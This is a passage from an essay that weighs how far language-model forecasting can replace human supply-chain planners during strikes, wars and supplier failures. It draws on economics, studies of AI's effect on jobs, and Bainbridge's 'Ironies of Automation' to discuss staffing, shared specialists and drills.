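None of these results is for political questions alone, so models could still be weaker on strikes and wars than on other subjects. But a company only needs a system that is more accurate than whoever would otherwise make the forecast, even if professional forecasters still beat it. The experts in Tetlock's earlier research did little better than chance. If a minister's next decision depends on public information, a good forecasting system can probably already predict it more accurately than most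 planners. Nobody seems to have tested this with planners, though, and a planner may have information that isn't public.

### What nobody has written down

A model can only read what somebody has written or recorded. Much of what General Motors' staff learned by visiting Japanese suppliers in 2011 wasn't on any website. If the pump factory's manager tells the importer's buyer that a casting machine is about to fail, a news search won't reveal it.

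However, a lot of this knowledge is unwritten only out of habit. If the buyer adds a two-line note to the system after each call, a model can use the note for every product that needs the casting. A model could also write to 300 suppliers in their own languages on the morning after an earthquake and sort the replies by noon, whereas GM's busiest visitor saw up to ten suppliers a day. Some companies also pay for information that ordinary models can't reach. Hindustan Times reports that Mantic, a British start-up, gives its system specialised data from behind paywalls.

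Private knowledge also matters more in some disruptions than in others. Before the American dock strike of 2024, the union announced its position in press releases and an official explained the president's position. When insurers stopped covering ships in the Strait of Hormuz, newspapers reported it. A model with access to these public sources could have used all of this information. Getting the facts would have been harder in 2011, when a supplier that feared losing its contract might have answered a written question with "no problems" and told the truth only to a visitor who had come to help.

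### False reports

*Beyond Numerical Time Series* (2026) tested specialised forecasting models with the wrong context, either replacing each text with an irrelevant one or attaching it to the wrong date. Most of the models remained sensitive to the incorrect information. General language models may be better at recognising an irrelevant text, but the results of *Dr-CiK* suggest that they are also easy to mislead.

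In a war, some people deliberately publish false reports. A union or an employer may exaggerate during negotiations, and a model that counts every copy of the claim as a separate source overestimates how likely the claim is to be true.

People have these problems too, but software has some advantages. It can compare the wording of 500 articles and trace them to one press release, which a planner has no time to do. It can also keep a record of how often each source was right. Preseen is trying to do this with news commentators, according to Hindustan Times. When Tang and colleagues filtered the misleading material out of Codex's results, a forecaster recovered about half of the gain the correct text would have provided. Better filtering would therefore help a lot, but a company has no list of which documents are misleading.

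### Training cut-offs

A language model's training data end on a certain date. If that date is in 2025, the data include thousands of pages describing ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, but nothing about them stopping in March 2026. Without new information, the model would plan the importer's shipments through the strait.

Web search largely solves this problem for any event that made the news. But a model may look up the event and still keep old assumptions about everything connected with it, such as freight rates, usual voyage times or which ports have spare capacity. A planner can reduce this risk by giving the model current figures for whatever the plan depends on.

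The cut-off also makes a model easier to test than a human planner. A developer can take a model whose data end before the 2024 dock strike, give it only articles from before 1 October 2024 and ask how long the strike will last. The developer can then change the instructions and repeat the test, which wouldn't work with a planner who remembers that the strike lasted three days. Companies that build forecasting systems already work this way. They risk adjusting the system until it fits the past questions, so they still need a final test on events that haven't happened yet.

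### Events without precedent

The importer's 32 deliveries through an open port provide little information about the risk of a closure. A language model's estimate of 3% per delivery may be right, but one closure, or one year without a closure, isn't enough to tell whether the estimate was good.

A model also learns from what experts have written. When energy experts met in 2007 and found a full closure of the Strait of Hormuz laughable, most published analyses probably took a similar view. A model trained on those analyses could easily have repeated it. The training method of Turtel and colleagues doesn't remove this problem, because it needs thousands of past outcomes, and the researchers left out the one recent period with extreme disruptions.

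A language model's training data covers far more cases than any planner has read about. The model can compare a possible closure with the sea mines of the 1980s, blockages of other canals and straits, and past decisions by insurers to withdraw cover. Each comparison is imperfect, but together they narrow the range of plausible estimates. A model can also estimate the probability of 10,000 scenarios every week at little cost and report those that have become more likely, whereas an expert group that meets for two days has to leave most of them out.

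With many forecasts, the company can also check the model's probabilities, though only as a group. If the model gives a 2% chance to each of 200 events that have never happened, and its probabilities are right, about four will occur. If 20 occur, its estimates are much too low, and the company can raise the others for such events. The check works poorly if one war causes ten of the events at once, and it can't distinguish 2% from 1%, because four events could easily occur by chance when two are expected.

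The difference between a 1% and a 5% chance of a closure matters most for cheap precautions. If the importer can reserve space on another route for $2,000 and thereby avoid a shortage that would cost $104,000, the reservation is worth buying whenever the chance of a closure is above about 2%. The company can ignore the difference when deciding on the 6,000 extra pumps, which are worth buying only if the chance is above 25%.

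## What is this work worth, and who will do it?

A company that can buy a good estimate of the chance of a strike from a forecasting system needs a reason to pay a contextualiser as well. Economists offer two possible reasons: useful facts are scattered among many people, and somebody has to judge what the outcomes are worth.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central planning, Friedrich Hayek argued that much valuable knowledge consists of scattered facts about particular times and places, and that no central office can collect them all. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Statistics lose such details because they add up things that differ in place and quality.

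A company's planning system resembles Hayek's central office because it receives dates and quantities but not what the factory manager said on the phone. Hayek's solution was the price system. A company that uses tin doesn't need to know why tin has become scarce, because a higher price is reason enough to use less, but no price rises when a single casting machine in a pump factory is about to fail.

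Software has made such facts cheaper to collect, but somebody still has to get the factory manager to talk.

### When does better prediction make judgement more valuable?

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats AI as an improvement in prediction. In its model, a person chooses between a safe action, whose payoff is fixed, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on what happens. Judgement means working out those payoffs, which takes mental effort. As long as judgement is not too difficult, it and prediction are complements, so an improvement in one makes the other more valuable.

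By this definition, estimating the chance of a port closure is prediction, even when an experienced planner does it. Deciding how bad it would be to run out of pumps is judgement. The argument is therefore no reason to think a contextualiser's job is safe if software learns to forecast strikes better than she does.

Suppose the importer doesn't know what a missing pump would cost. The cost is $10 if customers will wait and $50 if a hospital needs the pumps, and both are equally likely. The average is the $30 used earlier, and a surplus pump still costs $10. The table shows how much it would be worth to find out which cost applies before deciding on 6,000 extra pumps.

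| Forecast chance of a strike | Best choice if a missing pump costs $10 | Best choice if it costs $50 | Best choice without knowing | Average value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Buy none | Buy none | Buy none | $0 |
| 40% | Buy none | Buy 6,000 | Buy 6,000 | $6,000 |
| 100% | Buy 6,000 | Buy 6,000 | Buy 6,000 | $0 |

At a 40% chance, an extra pump costs $6 on average, while going without it costs $4 if customers will wait. Finding out whether they will wait therefore saves $2 on each of 6,000 pumps in half of the cases.

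Better prediction first raises the value of this judgement and then eliminates it. If the company knows only that strikes are rare, the question isn't worth a phone call. It becomes worth asking when a forecast identifies a risky month. With a perfect forecast, the answer would be irrelevant again, because the company would buy the pumps exactly when a strike was coming.

Other judgements remain valuable even with a perfect forecast. If 800 pumps are left and two customers each want all of them, the company still has to choose. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) likewise finds that better prediction by AI raises the returns to some types of judgement and lowers them for others.

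Software can also take over a judgement once somebody has written it down. According to the same paper, people exercise judgement when they can't express the objective as code. If the importer enters a rule that hospitals come first, then flooded towns, then farms, the planning system can ration pumps without consulting anyone. A person has to step in only when the rule gives a bad answer, such as sending a pump to a hospital that already has a spare.

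Judgement can also take too much work. Ten ports that may each be open or closed give 1,024 combinations, and nobody will work out the consequences of each. A good forecast shows which few deserve attention. If thinking those through still costs the company more than it saves, a simple precaution will serve it better.

### How many good calls pay for a specialist?

The importer's strike example can also be used to value a specialist's advice. Suppose she says that the chance of a strike is 40%, and the company buys 6,000 extra pumps. If her estimate is sound, the company gains $36,000 on average. If the chance is really 5%, it loses $48,000 on average. Her advice is worth following if the share of sound calls, s, satisfies:

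36,000 × s > 48,000 × (1 − s), so s > 57%

If 80% of her calls are sound, each is worth an average of 0.8 × $36,000 − 0.2 × $48,000 = $19,200. A specialist who costs $150,000 a year then has to make about eight such calls a year. All of these figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on her accuracy:

| Share of sound calls | Average gain per call | Calls needed each year |
|---|---|---|
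| 60% | $2,400 | 63 |
| 70% | $10,800 | 14 |
| 80% | $19,200 | 8 |
| 90% | $27,600 | 6 |

The importer doesn't face eight such decisions a year. If 80% of her calls are sound, about a third of them should end in a strike, so eight calls imply 2.6 strikes a year. If each port has one long strike every ten years, the company would need about 26 ports, each as important to it as the one it has. With a single port, her advice on strikes is worth about $5,800 a year, or two weeks of her pay. Advice on wars, floods and failing suppliers would add to that, but probably not enough to cover her cost at a company of this size. A company ten times as large would gain ten times as much from each call, so one call a year would cover it.

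The calculation also assumes that without her the company would buy nothing extra. If a forecasting system made sound calls 75% of the time at almost no cost, she would add only $4,200 per call and would need to make 36 a year. But she can also earn her pay by preventing unwise purchases. If a frightened manager wants to buy 6,000 pumps when the chance of a strike is 5%, stopping him saves $48,000 on average.

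A company will find it hard to tell whether its specialist is any good, and could easily dismiss a good one if it judges her by one year's results. Each purchase of 6,000 pumps saves $180,000 if a strike closes the port and wastes $60,000 if it doesn't. If she recommends eight such purchases in a year, two strikes are just enough to break even before her salary. If the strikes are independent, two or fewer will happen in almost half of all years, even though her advice is profitable on average.

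### Sheffi's case for people

In *Technology is not enough*, Sheffi argues that companies will keep needing people because people are flexible, form relationships and understand context. He writes that automation works well while conditions are stable, but that a large disruption calls for new priorities and new forms of cooperation.

His examples of relationships are persuasive. Lynn Torrel, who ran procurement at the manufacturer Flex, told an interviewer about urgent calls to suppliers during the pandemic, often to people she had known for many years. After the 2011 earthquake, General Motors' chief executive phoned his counterpart at the chip maker Freescale to find a substitute for a missing chip. Software can send such a request too, but a supplier short of chips has to choose whom to help, and may well choose somebody it knows.

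Sheffi's evidence on job numbers is weaker. In 2018 the head of the Chinese retailer JD.com said he hoped to cut its workforce from 160,000 to fewer than 80,000 within ten years. By 2020 it had grown to 310,000, faster than the company's sales. But only two of the ten years had passed, and the total doesn't separate planners from drivers and warehouse staff. Sheffi also cites a Deloitte study that found technology had eliminated 800,000 jobs in Britain between 2001 and 2015 and created nearly 3.5 million. Those figures cover the whole economy, so they can't show whether the number of planning jobs rose or fell.

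His later research is less reassuring for office workers. In *News Sentiment as a Dynamic Predictor of Job Automation Risk*, Bouquet, Sheffi and Kaboli (2026) used two million news articles to score how exposed 873 jobs are to AI. Their software matched each task in a job with related articles and averaged the articles' tone, giving more weight to articles closer to the task and to the subject of automation. Legal and teaching jobs were among the most exposed, and repair and kitchen jobs were among the least.

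The scores measure what newspapers write about AI. Bouquet and colleagues assume this coverage both reflects technical progress and influences executives. The scores correlated fairly well with one established measure of exposure to AI (0.67) but hardly at all with another (0.12).

In *AI and the Transportation Workforce*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2025) applied the same approach to American transport and warehousing, which employs 5.1 million people. They found that AI could significantly affect 186 of 990 tasks, which together account for the work of 1.1 million full-time employees. But none of the 51 jobs was highly exposed in all its tasks, so they expect AI to make workers more productive rather than replace them completely. They attribute a 0.3% fall in employment in the wider logistics sector in 2024 to a weak freight market, not to AI.

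Their list of highly exposed jobs includes dispatchers, inventory clerks, and cargo and freight agents. In the importer's example, a freight agent gave the first warning of the strike. If software takes over the agent's bookings and paperwork, the importer may save on fees but lose the person who would have mentioned the strike while arranging a shipment.

*Technology is not enough* treats personal relationships as one of people's main advantages over machines. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, provide mixed evidence on this. They estimate that software built on language models could speed up tasks that make up about 40% of American labour and 51% of its cost. These are mainly non-routine thinking tasks and interpersonal tasks that involve thinking. But non-routine interpersonal tasks also make up a large share of the work that AI doesn't affect. A language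 model might halve the time a buyer needs to prepare for a difficult negotiation, but the supplier would still expect to meet her in person.

The study also gives little weight to crises. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate the time spent on each task from how often workers do it, assuming every task takes equally long. They acknowledge that this may understate the time spent on rare, long tasks, such as finding a new motor maker after a flood.

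MIT's transport and logistics centre, which Sheffi directs, estimates that Claude could do the work of about 18 million American employees if every employer used it fully. Berry (2026), in *MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics Launches AI Labor Exposure Map*, stresses that this estimate of exposure is a scenario, not a prediction of layoffs.

### What employers want from planners

*Supply Chain Planning 2026* (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 180 planning leaders by the consultancy BCG in late 2025. Of these leaders, 64% put global trade and geopolitics among their three greatest external challenges. But only 12% expected AI to transform the monitoring of geopolitical and supplier risks, and only 7% said that generative AI or AI agents had already delivered some of their most valuable results. Companies with advanced technology were using AI to assist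 planners, not to replace them. BCG sells advice on such projects, and the survey asked leaders for opinions, not staff numbers. AI agents have also improved since the survey.

A shortage of skilled people was among the top three internal challenges for 23% of the leaders, compared with 78% for inaccurate or poorly coordinated forecasts. Berry (2026), in *The Supply Chain Skills Gap AI Left Behind*, argues that planners now have to evaluate AI tools, interpret their output and understand the limits of the data. The article also advertises an MIT course that teaches these skills.

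Some commentators have proposed job titles for parts of the contextualiser's work. In *What is the future of work?*, an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, Ono describes an "AI work architect", who sets the limits within which AI works, and an "AI steward", who checks its output against what is happening on the ground. The steward would know, for example, that warehouse staff hesitate near a robot whose movements are technically acceptable. An expert quoted in Inbound Logistics' *What New Job Will AI Create in Logistics/Supply Chain Management?* expects companies to hire a "predictive logistics operations manager", who would use AI to forecast delays and flag risks early. These are predictions and proposals, and Ono allows that companies may simply add the responsibilities to existing jobs, which is also more likely at a company like the importer.

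### Losing the skill between crises

A planner who handles only the exceptions may become worse at handling them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to take over when the automation fails. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary operation, but the automation removes the regular practice that keeps operators skilled. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant can rely on what they learned from running it by hand, experience that later supervisors lack.

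The importer's current planner may have set lead times herself for years and know which weeks before a holiday always cause delays. Her successor may only have approved the system's estimates. If a long strike happens on average once every ten years, a planner who stays four years has only about a one-in-three chance of experiencing one.

Fewer young people may be learning the ordinary work as well. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026), in *Across the Atlantic*, tracked employment at large companies in the United States and the European Union. From October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, to October 2025, entry-level employment fell by 8.6% in the American companies and 8.1% in the European ones. One level up, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 4% to 5% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for company-wide changes. Bagnoli and colleagues caution that these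 declines don't prove AI was the cause.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, which uses data on 62 million American workers, comes closer to a direct test. It treats a company as having adopted generative AI if it advertised for staff to introduce it, and finds that junior employment fell sharply after adoption. Both studies combine many occupations, so planners may have fared better or worse. But if companies also stop hiring junior planners, they will eventually have nobody with ten years' experience to call on in a crisis.

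Experienced staff are also a safeguard if the planning system stops working. In June 2017, malware from a Russian attack on Ukraine shut down the computers of the shipping company Maersk, which ran operations at 76 ports and on 800 ships. Sheffi writes that staff at the affected companies had to work by hand, relying on old plans and their own memory, until colleagues repaired the systems.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or having them train on a simulator. Companies could adapt the first idea to planning. MIT CTL's *AI’s supporting role in supply chains* quotes a book by Sheffi that describes a person as fully in the loop if she must do at least one essential step every time. For instance, the importer could have its planner enter her own lead-time estimate before the system shows one. The company should record her estimate but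 not use it in ordinary weeks, when corrections often make a forecast worse. She would get some practice, and the company would learn how accurate she is.

Without such a rule, the practice will probably disappear. Agrawal and his co-authors show that people will let machines make some decisions that human input would improve. Hosseini Dolatabad, in *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era*, adds that employees may follow an algorithm because disagreeing with it feels risky for their careers. Delegating an order saves a few minutes right away, but the resulting loss of skill becomes visible only in the next strike.

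### A permanent team, a crisis team, a shared service or drills?

A permanent team makes sense for a company that uses dozens of ports or has hundreds of suppliers. Such a team can notice a strike threat months ahead and build relationships before it needs them. Procter & Gamble, for example, keeps several hundred people in an office near Walmart's headquarters to look after that one customer.

The team also needs useful work in quiet months. Garro and colleagues describe a medical technology company whose planning system had the wrong lead times and capacity limits, so it proposed too much production and planners had to override it by hand. Correcting these figures, along with the forecasts and stock records, cut the demand in the system by about $100 million within months. Contextualisers could do much of this work between crises, which would keep them familiar with the supply chain.

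A crisis team costs almost nothing until a company needs it. General Motors could form one after the 2011 earthquake because it already employed experienced engineers and supply-chain staff who knew its products and suppliers well. A small importer has no such staff to draw on. A crisis team also starts work only after the event, so someone else has to notice early warnings, such as a strike ballot six weeks before a walkout.

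Small companies could share a specialist. If 26 importers that use one port each were to pay about $5,800 a year apiece, they could employ the $150,000 specialist, and her advice on strikes would just cover her cost. It would be cheaper if they all used the same port, because she would have to follow only one set of negotiations. But they would then all try to book the same ships on the day she raised her estimate, and any mistake she made would hurt them all. A shared specialist is also less likely to hear about the casting machine, because the pump factory's manager has no reason to confide in someone who works for 25 other companies.

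Drills preserve skill without adding staff. If a working day costs $600 per person, a yearly one-day drill for five people costs $3,000. That is about half of what good advice on strikes is worth to the importer, and the drill would also help in a flood. The planner could read the news from an old strike at a port she doesn't know, one week at a time, and enter a closure date, a probability and an expiry date in a copy of the planning system. The company could then compare her entries with what happened.

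Bainbridge saw that people cannot use a simulator to rehearse a fault nobody has thought of, and drills have the same weakness. The energy experts who left a closure of the Strait of Hormuz out of their 2022 exercise would have left it out of a drill too. Practising steps that every disruption requires, such as tracing which products a closed plant affects, is therefore better than memorising a plan for one kind of strike.

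The importer can't justify a permanent team and is too small to assemble much of a crisis team. It could subscribe to a shared service that forecasts strikes and wars, and hold a drill once a year. Its own buyer should keep visiting the pump factory, because no outside service will ask about the casting machine.
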